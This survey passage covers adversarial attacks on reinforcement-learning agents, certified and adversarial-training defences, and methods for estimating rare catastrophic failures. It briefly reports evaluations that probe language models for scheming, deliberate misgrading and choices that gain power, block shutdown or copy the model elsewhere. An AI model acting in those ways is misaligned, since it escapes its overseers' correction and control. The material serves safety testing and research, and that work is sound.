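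In experiments, $B(s)$ is usually a box in which each pixel or sensor reading may differ from its true value by at most $\epsilon$. The adversary's set consists of every way of choosing alterations inside the box at each step.

When an adversary can change what the agent observes, the best policy may have to act at random, which is never necessary when the agent sees the true state. Suppose there are three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, action 1 earns it in the other two, and the wrong action earns nothing. A policy that is perfect with true observations earns zero if the adversary shows it the second state whenever it is in the first, and the first whenever it is in the second or third. Choosing an action by coin toss earns half the reward on average, whatever the adversary shows. Zhang and colleagues also prove that sometimes no policy is best from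 every starting state.

### How much return a false observation can cost

A false observation does harm only if it changes what the agent does. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures such a change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two action distributions give to any set of actions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Zhang and colleagues proved that the return lost to the worst permitted adversary is at most a constant times the largest such distance. Their constant was slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct it and replace the largest distance over all states with an average:

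$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return without an attack, $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ is the expected return under the worst adversary, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The average is over the states the agent visits without an attack. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the number of steps at which the adversary can change an action, and the other reflects the number of later rewards that a changed action can affect. With $\gamma=0.99$, the correction raises the constant by only 1%.

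The bound is loose, however. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200. The bound reaches 200 when false observations shift the action probabilities by only one percentage point. It guarantees a drop of at most 10 only if the shift stays below 0.05 percentage points.

Its main use is to justify a penalty during training. Zhang and colleagues add a term to the ordinary loss that grows with the change an adversary could cause in the agent's actions. For a robot policy that outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

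$$\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

summed over states visited in training. This is the largest squared change in the average action, measured relative to the noise. An Atari agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value has a distance of either 0 or 1, so for such agents the penalty instead pushes the value of the best action above the others throughout the box.

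The maximum inside the penalty is hard to find. Convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds, which gives an upper limit on the change. A gradient search can look for the maximum directly but may miss it. The search needs added noise because the gradient is zero at the unaltered observation. Andam and colleagues found that the original code made this noise far too small early in training, and that most later codebases inherited the mistake.

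### Atari agents and certified loss bounds

On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The attacker takes ten gradient steps to find a change that alters the agent's action. Each cell shows the average score without and with the attack.

| Game | Ordinary training | Half of training frames attacked | Penalty with convex relaxation |
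|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

An invisible change to the frames lowered the ordinary Pong agent's score from the best possible to the worst. Training on attacked frames, the most obvious form of adversarial training, lowered normal scores and gave no protection. Training with the penalty prevented almost all the damage, and a 50-step attack was no more effective against it than a 10-step attack.

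Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train on a certified bound in a different way. Their method, RADIAL, passes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through the network, layer by layer. The result is an interval for each action's estimated value that holds for every permitted alteration. If the interval of the chosen action lies wholly above the others, no alteration can change the choice. If $a$ is the action taken, $y$ another action, and $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ the lower and upper limits, the added loss is

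$$\sum_{y}\underbrace{\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)}_{\text{how much worse } y \text{ is}}\cdot\underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\eta\big)}_{\text{overlap plus a margin}}.$$

The first factor makes the agent ignore overlaps between equally good actions. Confusing two actions is harmless when both lead to the same result, so the network doesn't need to use capacity to separate them. The margin $\eta$ is half the difference between the two actions' values.

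For robots, whose actions vary continuously, RADIAL instead minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under attack. Under the one-level attack, RADIAL scored 44,445 on RoadRunner and 1,350 on BankHeist. Training took 17 hours, compared with 35 for the penalty method.

### What a certificate covers

Both methods can produce certificates. For an Atari agent, a certificate guarantees that a given network takes the same action on a given frame however an attacker changes the pixels within $\epsilon$. For a robot, it bounds how much the attacker can change the action. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the penalty, 100% of actions during play were certified on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner.

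Certifying every action is much more valuable than certifying nearly all of them. If an attacker cannot change any action in an episode, the game goes as it would have without the attack, so the score is guaranteed too. At 98.4%, about 16 decisions in a thousand lack a certificate. A different action at any of them leads to unchecked frames, and the certificates on the original path no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a "certified reward" is impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks. In their tests, the RoadRunner agent's score did not drop under attack even though more than half its actions had no certificate, but that result depends on the attacks they tried.

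Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" because such methods provide no certificates "on unseen data", so each new frame needs its own calculation. The certificate also guarantees only that the action stays the same, not that it is a good one, so an agent that always crashes can have a perfect certification rate. It does not cover changes above the chosen limit, such as a pixel that changes by two levels when the limit was one.

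An agent can score well under an attack even when the score that can be guaranteed is much lower. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate a worst-case score by listing, at each step, the actions that the certified limits do not rule out, and making the agent take the one it rates lowest. An ordinary agent trained with a different algorithm kept its perfect 21 on Pong under the gradient attack, but its estimated worst-case score was −21. Either the agent is robust and the limits were too loose to show it, or the attack was too weak to reveal that it is not. One weakness of the attack is that it tries to change the agent's action without considering whether the new action is worse, and it sometimes raised the score.

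### Training against a learned adversary

An attacker that plans ahead does more damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use the fact that finding the worst adversary for a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, acts by showing the agent a false one, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. In theory, solving this problem gives the worst possible adversary. A neural network only approximates that adversary, but the attack doesn't need access to the agent's gradients.

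The strongest earlier attack made a simulated four-legged ant nearly stop, reducing its return from 5,687 to 268. The learned adversary made the ant walk backwards, reducing its return to −872.

Part of this weakness remains even without a neural network. In a small grid world, an agent with an exact table of the best moves repeatedly walked into a trap when the adversary shifted its observed position by one square. An agent that also used past observations earned an almost perfect reward against the same adversary. A false observation can be convincing on its own, but it may not fit with where the agent was a moment earlier. Making a network respond more smoothly doesn't give the agent a memory of past observations.

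The resulting method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), puts this adversary into the usual training loop. The most robust version adds a network with memory and the 2020 smoothness penalty. The table shows the average return without an attack and the lowest return under six types of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and report the one with median robustness.

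| Robot | Ordinary | Penalty only | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

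Memory helped only when the agent trained against an adversary. An agent with memory but no adversary in training still fell to −513 on the ant and −886 on the half-cheetah.

The six types of attack included random noise, several gradient methods and newly trained adversaries, while ATLA had trained against only one learned adversary at a time. Its robustness therefore transferred to attacks it had not trained against. All six attacks stayed within the same limit $\epsilon$, so the result is good evidence of robustness to alterations that the training adversary could have produced but didn't. It doesn't show whether ATLA withstands larger alterations or other kinds.

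### Why a few attackers are not enough

A badly tuned attacker makes its victim look robust. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues measured how much tuning matters for an attack called PA-AD, in which a learned policy picks a target action and a gradient step then finds a small change to the victim's observation that pushes the victim towards that action. They trained six kinds of defended agent and attacked each with 432 configurations of PA-AD. The strongest 5% of configurations (about 22) for each defence overlapped little with those for the other defences.

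Their full test used 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 attackers that choose the false observation directly, as ATLA's adversary does, and 432 attackers that learn to estimate the value of the victim's actions and use the estimate to guide a gradient search. On the walker, one defence's worst return was 4,701 against the direct attackers, 3,737 against the PA-AD attackers and 1,624 against the value-guided attackers. Testing with only the direct attackers would have overstated the defence's worst known return almost threefold.

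Average returns also hide such failures. In one comparison of five agents, the one with the highest mean return across the 432 configurations failed catastrophically against some of them. Very few attackers may be responsible for a low worst-case return. On the walker, the agent with the smoothness penalty had a worst return of 401, compared with 2,155 for Advis, a method that Andam and colleagues propose, which estimates worst-case returns by reweighting ordinary training episodes. Yet when they averaged over the worst 5% of attackers, the agent with the penalty did better than Advis. If 1% of attackers can find a weakness, a random sample of 30 attackers misses it about three times in four, and a sample of 200 still misses it 13% of the time.

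Comparisons with older papers are less clear. For agents trained with the penalty, the worst return on the walker fell from 2,908 in the 2021 tests to 401 in the 2026 tests, but on the half-cheetah it rose from 3,028 to 3,796, even though the 2026 tests used more attackers. The 2026 tests also used new agents, trained in a newer version of the simulator, so the change in attackers can't explain the whole difference.

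The second September paper, by the same researchers, examined combinations of defences in equally large tests. Earlier studies had often added the smoothness penalty to other methods, which made it hard to tell what each contributed. Andam and colleagues tested the methods separately and in combination. On the half-cheetah, adding the penalty raised the worst return of WocaR-RL, which trains an extra network to estimate worst-case values, from −89 to 4,397. On the walker, it raised RADIAL's worst return from 543 to 3,977. They also prove a bound on the lost return for each method. Each bound contains the method's own training term plus a total variation term, which explains why the penalty helps both.

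Their own methods adjust the weight of the penalty during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen share of the return, called the tolerance. The lowest returns for the best of these methods were 4,802 on the half-cheetah, 4,644 on the walker and 1,487 on the hopper. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results, but the hopper still lost 43% of its return under the worst attack. Training does not guarantee that losses stay within the tolerance, because its formula drops some terms of the bound and estimates others from samples.

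Thoroughly testing one method on one robot took about 1,382 processor-hours, because every attacker has to learn separately against each victim. Random searches of 7 to 56 configurations needed less computation. As they grew, they came close to the strongest attack in the full grid but never beat it. Thorough searches are also difficult for adaptive attacks on language-model agents, where the attacker may be a person.

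### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Robust training raised some agents' returns even without an attack. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the penalty raised a simulated humanoid's return from 5,271 to 6,624. With a different learning algorithm, the ant's return rose from 1,487 to 2,254 and the walker's from 1,870 to 4,540. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps on tasks with many sensor readings, which are hard to learn; the humanoid has 376. But in the 2021 tests, the half-cheetah's return without an attack roughly halved, from 7,117 to 3,632. The gains show that the penalty can make learning easier, but they were measured in the same unaltered simulator that the agents trained in, so they are not evidence about new conditions.

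In principle, an agent can be robust without performing worse when it is not under attack. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) considers alterations too small to change which action is best. An agent that always takes the best action for the state it sees then also takes the best action for its true state. It loses nothing under attack, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy. The three-state example breaks this condition because the adversary can show the agent a state where the opposite action is best.

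Training does not find this ideal policy. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary they could learn. Each cell shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary | Strongest adversary | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 32% |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 56% |
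| Half-cheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 72% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 68% |

The adversarially trained ant scores almost as well under attack as without one, but both scores are low. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps. The policies between a cautious one and an excellent one are often fragile, and the strongest adversary makes them score very badly, so learning stops at a mediocre policy that is hard to disturb. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

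The proposed remedy is a milder adversary, which looks for the alteration that most changes the agent's action probabilities, regardless of the effect on its return. This change alone raised the return without an attack by 75% to 156%, depending on the robot, and the worst return under attack by 4% to 209%. Mixing in ordinary training brought returns without an attack to between 3,684 and 5,024, close to or above those of ordinary agents, and worst returns to between 1,340 and 3,181. Most of the loss of return in the table therefore came from how the agents learned, not from robustness itself.

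### Larger changes, new levels and natural image changes

Some robustness extends beyond the trained limit. Oikarinen and colleagues trained Atari agents for changes of one brightness level and attacked them with changes of up to five. On RoadRunner, RADIAL's score fell from 44,495 without an attack to 39,560 at three levels and 23,820 at five. The 2020 penalty's score fell to 20,170 and 3,350. On Pong at five levels, RADIAL still scored a perfect 21, while the 2020 penalty's score fell to −19.75. A certificate computed for one level doesn't cover these larger changes, so the networks must have generalised. Oikarinen and colleagues point out weaknesses in the gradient method used for these attacks, so a better attack might lower the scores further.

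They also tested agents on game levels that had not appeared in training. In Fruitbot, a game of steering a robot past obstacles to collect fruit, the ordinary agent scored 26.1 without an attack and 8.5 when an attack could change each pixel by up to five intensity levels. The RADIAL agent scored 26.1 and 25.8. Its resistance to pixel changes carried over to new levels, but it played them no better than the ordinary agent when there was no attack.

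The picture changes when the alteration is of a different kind. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied simple image changes that need no knowledge of the agent. Besides compression artefacts, these were the changes and their sizes in two games:

| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | pixel values × 1.2, plus 40 | pixel values × 1.7, plus 40 |
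| Median blur | 5 × 5 pixels | 3 × 3 pixels |
| Rotation | 1.4° | 3° |
| Shift | 1 pixel in each direction | 2 pixels across, 1 down |
| Perspective | corners move by up to 1 pixel | corners move by up to 3 pixels |

Many image changes that a person would hardly notice fall far outside a limit of one brightness level per pixel. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white.

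At these sizes, nearly every agent's score collapsed, regardless of how it was trained. Korkmaz measures the loss as a share of the gap between the agent's normal score and the game's minimum. Every agent lost at least 88% of that gap under every change except blur. Blur hurt the ordinary agents more. On BankHeist they lost 98%, while agents trained with the 2020 penalty lost 0.3%. On Pong, ordinary agents lost 100%, RADIAL agents lost 90% and agents trained with the penalty lost 81%.

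The evidence that adversarial training does harm comes from varying the size of the changes. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 levels, the adversarially trained agent lost almost its entire score and the ordinary agent lost hardly any. The ordinary agents were also more robust across a wide range of rotations, contrast changes and compression artefacts. Korkmaz argues that adversarial alterations mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas the natural changes affect other spatial scales, so training against adversarial alterations can leave an agent more exposed to natural ones. The blur result on BankHeist fits this explanation, since blur removes fine detail, and an agent that has learned to ignore that detail should not need it.

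The smallest of these brightness changes would fall within the limit of five levels per pixel that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, where their agents mostly kept their scores. The gradient attack may have failed to find uniform brightening, or the result may depend on the game and agent. Korkmaz's direct comparison at fixed sizes covers only two games. It supports the conclusion that making agents more resistant to small pixel changes can make them less resistant to natural ones, but it gives no reason to trust ordinary agents, which also failed at the larger sizes. Oikarinen and colleagues say that future versions of RADIAL should cover brightness and contrast, and that their method does not address changes in the environment itself.

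### New kinds of error in a real robot

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) examined how such side effects appear in the behaviour of a mobile robot that follows a person at about one metre. One network recognises gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns laser scans into motor commands. The robot learned from demonstrations, without rewards, so the evidence is only indirectly relevant to reinforcement learning.

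Errors can be transient, systematic or conditional. A transient error is a single wrong output surrounded by correct ones, such as a momentary jerk. A systematic error affects every input, like a steering wheel that always pulls to one side. A conditional error affects one region of inputs, while outputs elsewhere are accurate on average.

Their training method generalises adversarial training by replacing the small box around each example with any region of inputs that share a correct output. For instance, a designer could require the robot to stop for every scan that shows an obstacle directly ahead. Training continues until the worst loss in all these regions is provably below a threshold $\delta$. Lechner and colleagues then prove that the expected loss inside the regions is no higher than the expected loss outside them:

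$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{inside}]\ \le\ \delta\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{outside}]$$

The first inequality restates the stopping rule. The second assumes that the average training loss is at least $\delta$ and that the loss on new data is no lower than the training loss. The theorem therefore shows that errors concentrate outside the protected regions, but not that there are more errors than ordinary training would have produced. With further assumptions, including that distant examples do not affect each other, Lechner and colleagues argue that the additional errors should appear near the edges of the protected regions.

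In the robot experiments, networks with ordinary training drove best in the real world, although crafted patterns could make the robot crash. The safety-trained networks were provably immune to those patterns but drove significantly worse, and the strictness of the safety requirement affected driving performance more than anything else. The humanoid trials on real terrain, which used an adversary that attacked only at vulnerable moments, had the opposite result.

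## Searching for rare catastrophic failures

The robot and Atari tests measured average returns, or success rates over a modest number of attempts. Designers need to know about catastrophic failures even if they happen only once in 100,000 episodes, and tests this small almost never contain one.

### How many clean episodes it takes

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in $N$ episodes is

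$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN},$$

which falls to 5% when $pN=\ln 20\approx 3$. If $N$ episodes pass without a failure, testers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. To support a rate below one in 100,000, they need 300,000 episodes without a failure.

A shorter run without failures is weak evidence, because an agent that fails on average once in 100,000 episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 episodes without a failure. Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in a million has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the full test of 300,000 episodes, and a single failure raises the number of episodes required to about 474,000. Retraining the agent to fix that failure produces a new agent, which must be tested from the beginning.

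Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car maker for whom one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/N$ rule, the company would need about 300 million crash-free miles to show that its car is worth releasing. The same problem arose in simulation, where one of their humanoid robots fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on 300,000 random episodes, more than it was trained on, would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

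### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

Their method saves episodes by choosing the starting conditions. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agent. A racing car fails if it hits a wall, and its starting condition is the shape of the track. A humanoid has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres, and its starting condition is a pose. Drawing a track or a pose costs almost nothing, while running an episode is expensive. The method works as follows:

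1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting condition $x$. Earlier versions of the agent fail often, so the records contain many failures to learn from.
3. To find a failure, draw 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, and run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat until the agent fails.
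4. To estimate the failure rate, draw random starting conditions, keep each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and run the agent on those that remain. Then correct for the selection.

The correction uses importance weights. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a starting condition under ordinary random testing and $Q(x)$ its probability after the selection. With $c_i=1$ if episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

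$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

For example, suppose one pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the agent falls from awkward poses 1% of the time and never from others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who picks awkward poses half the time gives each episode that starts from one a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 start from awkward poses and about five end in a fall, so the estimate is $5\times0.002/1000$, or one in 100,000. Random testing would need hundreds of thousands of episodes for an equally precise estimate.

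The estimate equals the true failure rate on average, no matter how poor the predictor is, as long as every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of being tested. A better predictor reduces the spread of the estimates. If the predictions are exact, the square root in step 4 makes that spread as small as possible.

The table compares random testing with the predictor. The first two rows give the expected number of episodes, taking the median over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

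| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a fall by the humanoid took 77 hours of computing with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor saves much less computing when the goal is to estimate the failure rate, because one weak spot is enough to produce a failure, while a good estimate requires sampling every common way of failing.

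Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls during training. They usually needed about 10,000 episodes to find a fall this way. But one agent had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others, so retesting an agent on its old failures can make it look safer than it is.

The predictor also helps to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 versions had never failed and could not be ranked. Testing with the predictor found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select. The last version was not the most reliable, because training on random episodes seldom includes a failure the agent could learn from.

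### What the adversary was not allowed to choose

Uesato and colleagues limited their adversary to inputs from "the distribution on which the agent is trained". They took the humanoid's poses from recordings of another agent that had stayed upright, so standing was possible from every pose and any fall was a failure of the agent. The restriction also makes it possible to estimate a failure rate from the adversary's search. A search through arbitrary conditions could not provide one, because the weights correct for each condition's probability in ordinary testing and can't be applied to conditions that never occur there.

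That rate holds for one distribution of poses on one simulated floor. It doesn't cover a push, a slippery surface or a pose missing from the recordings. A similar estimate for a Go program wouldn't cover an opponent who steers the game into positions that ordinary play never reaches. Applying the rate to a different deployment distribution requires the change-of-distribution bound, including its term for conditions that testing could not produce.

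The driving agent was a partial exception to the restriction. It trained on tracks with sharper turns than the ordinary ones, a hand-made form of adversarial training, and the adversary then searched the ordinary tracks. Each agent trained for about 270,000 episodes, but fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come from the ordinary distribution. Ordinary tracks were thousands of times as common in testing as in training, so the bound would have guaranteed almost nothing. Even so, training on the sharper turns cut the failure rate on ordinary tracks about 20-fold, although the agents still crashed into a wall on roughly one in 1,000. This is good evidence that learning can carry over from harder conditions to easier ones of the same kind.

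### When the final agent fails in new ways

The predictor learns from earlier agents, so it helps only if the final agent fails in similar conditions. It doesn't need to estimate the overall failure rate accurately, because the search selects poses by their ranking, which would stay the same if every prediction were ten times too high. But the search can miss a kind of failure that earlier agents didn't have, or had too rarely for the predictor to learn.

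Suppose the humanoid in the earlier example also falls every time it starts from a second kind of pose, which makes up one in 50,000 poses and never made its predecessors fall. The true failure rate is now three in 100,000. The tester still starts half the episodes from awkward poses and draws the rest at random from the others, so each episode has only about a one in 100,000 chance of starting from the new kind. A test of 1,000 episodes misses it 99% of the time and gives an estimate of about one in 100,000, a third of the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, the new failure appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but almost every individual test makes the humanoid look safer than it is.

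Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors. The humanoid's predictor reduces this risk by giving higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its records. Testers can also run random testing alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In their experiments, the estimates agreed with brute-force counts over 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, so the predecessors had covered the important failures. A tester with a limited budget couldn't run that many episodes to check this.

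### People searching for a text classifier's mistakes

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried to train away rare failures using an adversary that could choose inputs from outside the ordinary distribution. They trained a text classifier rather than an agent. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Letting an injury through counted as a catastrophe.

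The first classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly derived from fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then collected its failures in three rounds, retraining after each. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the last round, contractors used software that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers kept the training set the same size by removing one ordinary example for each adversarial one they added.

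The filter rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% predicted probability of injury. This discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers rated the accepted ones about as good as unfiltered text. The table compares the first and final classifiers.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
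| Average time to find a failure with software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training, with or without the software. Reliability on ordinary text did not measurably change, but the test was too small to reveal a moderate improvement. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, so its true miss rate could be as high as 0.26%, and a classifier that missed half as many could easily have produced the same count. Obtaining those injuries required labelling 100,033 excerpts.

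In the experiment, passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed. A predictor built from the earlier classifiers might have found these weaknesses.

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described the original announcement as too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate, and serious failures remained. After about 40 minutes with the software, one researcher produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass the filter.

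The doubled search times provided little evidence about such cases, because the contractors mostly found borderline examples, such as a remark implying that somebody had been killed the day before. They were pushing the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them towards ambiguous injuries. The classifier also learned little from the examples it did receive. With the rejection threshold at 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted examples harmless, although about two-thirds of them were injurious.

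Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' methods. If so, the classifier learned to flag text that looked like an attack, but didn't get better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The result on ordinary text is consistent with this explanation, but doesn't prove it. Redwood Research proposes retraining after many small batches of attacks, so that contractors would have to abandon each trick once it stopped working. It doesn't regard the experiment as proof that adversarial training fails, since larger models and better training choices might have produced better results.

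### Estimating rare failures of language models

Developers still often report that a language model showed no failures in a modest number of trials. For example, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming showed no deliberate misgrading in 2,800 test runs. By the $3/N$ rule, this supports a failure rate below about one in 930. Newer methods extract more information from each run by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

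These probabilities can show how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure, for each query in a test set, the probability that the model's response shows a given bad behaviour. They then extrapolate from the worst queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$ they find that roughly

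$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\approx k\ln n+b,$$

where they fit $k$ and $b$ to the ten worst test queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten.

They also tested behaviour closer to an agent's. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 job descriptions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which increased its power, prevented its shutdown or copied it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had yet made the bad choice more likely than the good one. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

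The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error. It can predict too few when the test set misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails.

Other methods use a less safe version of the model where Uesato used weaker agents. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less safe by altering its internal activations, sample its replies, and apply importance weights to estimate the original model's failure rate. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Their estimates also show that testing one wording of a request can reveal little about another. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability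 of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of a model, $M$ before safety training and $N$ after it. They exaggerate the difference between the two in the unsafe direction:

$$\ln p_\alpha=\ln p_M+\alpha\,(\ln p_M-\ln p_N)+\text{constant}$$

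Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the safer model, $\alpha=0$ gives the earlier one, and positive values give models less safe than either. In one example, the safer model should compare two secret passwords without leaking timing information, and it almost always does so. At $\alpha=4.5$, 124 of 1,024 attempts used an insecure comparison. The token probabilities of those failures show how fast the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line in $\alpha$, extending that line back to $\alpha=-1$ gives the safer model's rate. (Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* uses a similar method that fits the line to several such measurements.) Across 41 tests on short pieces of code, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

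The same experiments included cases where the less safe model fails differently from the safer one. In each of 12 tests on longer code, Reichherzer and colleagues measured the share of the safer model's failures that also occurred in the less safe model. When that share was at least 90%, the estimate from importance weighting was within a factor of 1.6 of the direct count. In one test with no overlap, the estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate. Extending the line gave 131% of the true rate in that test, but only 12% in another test with little overlap. Testers can't measure the overlap in advance, because that requires many examples of the rare failures they are trying to avoid counting.

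Autonomous agents make the problem more urgent, since a single bad run could delete a company's database. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times. They train a copy of a model to produce a chosen rare event, with a penalty that discourages the copy from finding only one way to produce it. In their most easily checked tests, this used less than 1/800 of the computation that direct sampling needed for events rarer than one in ten million. They chose events whose true probabilities could be calculated, mostly appearances of a particular token in short texts by two small models.

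Longer runs are harder because the importance weight of a run is the product of its tokens' weights. If each token has a weight of 1.01, the product is about 1.6 after 50 tokens and about $10^{43}$ after 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model without using a second one, and concentrate their sampling on partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues suggest adding a program that simulates the user. The estimated failure rate would then depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

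## Go programs trained against strategies that beat them

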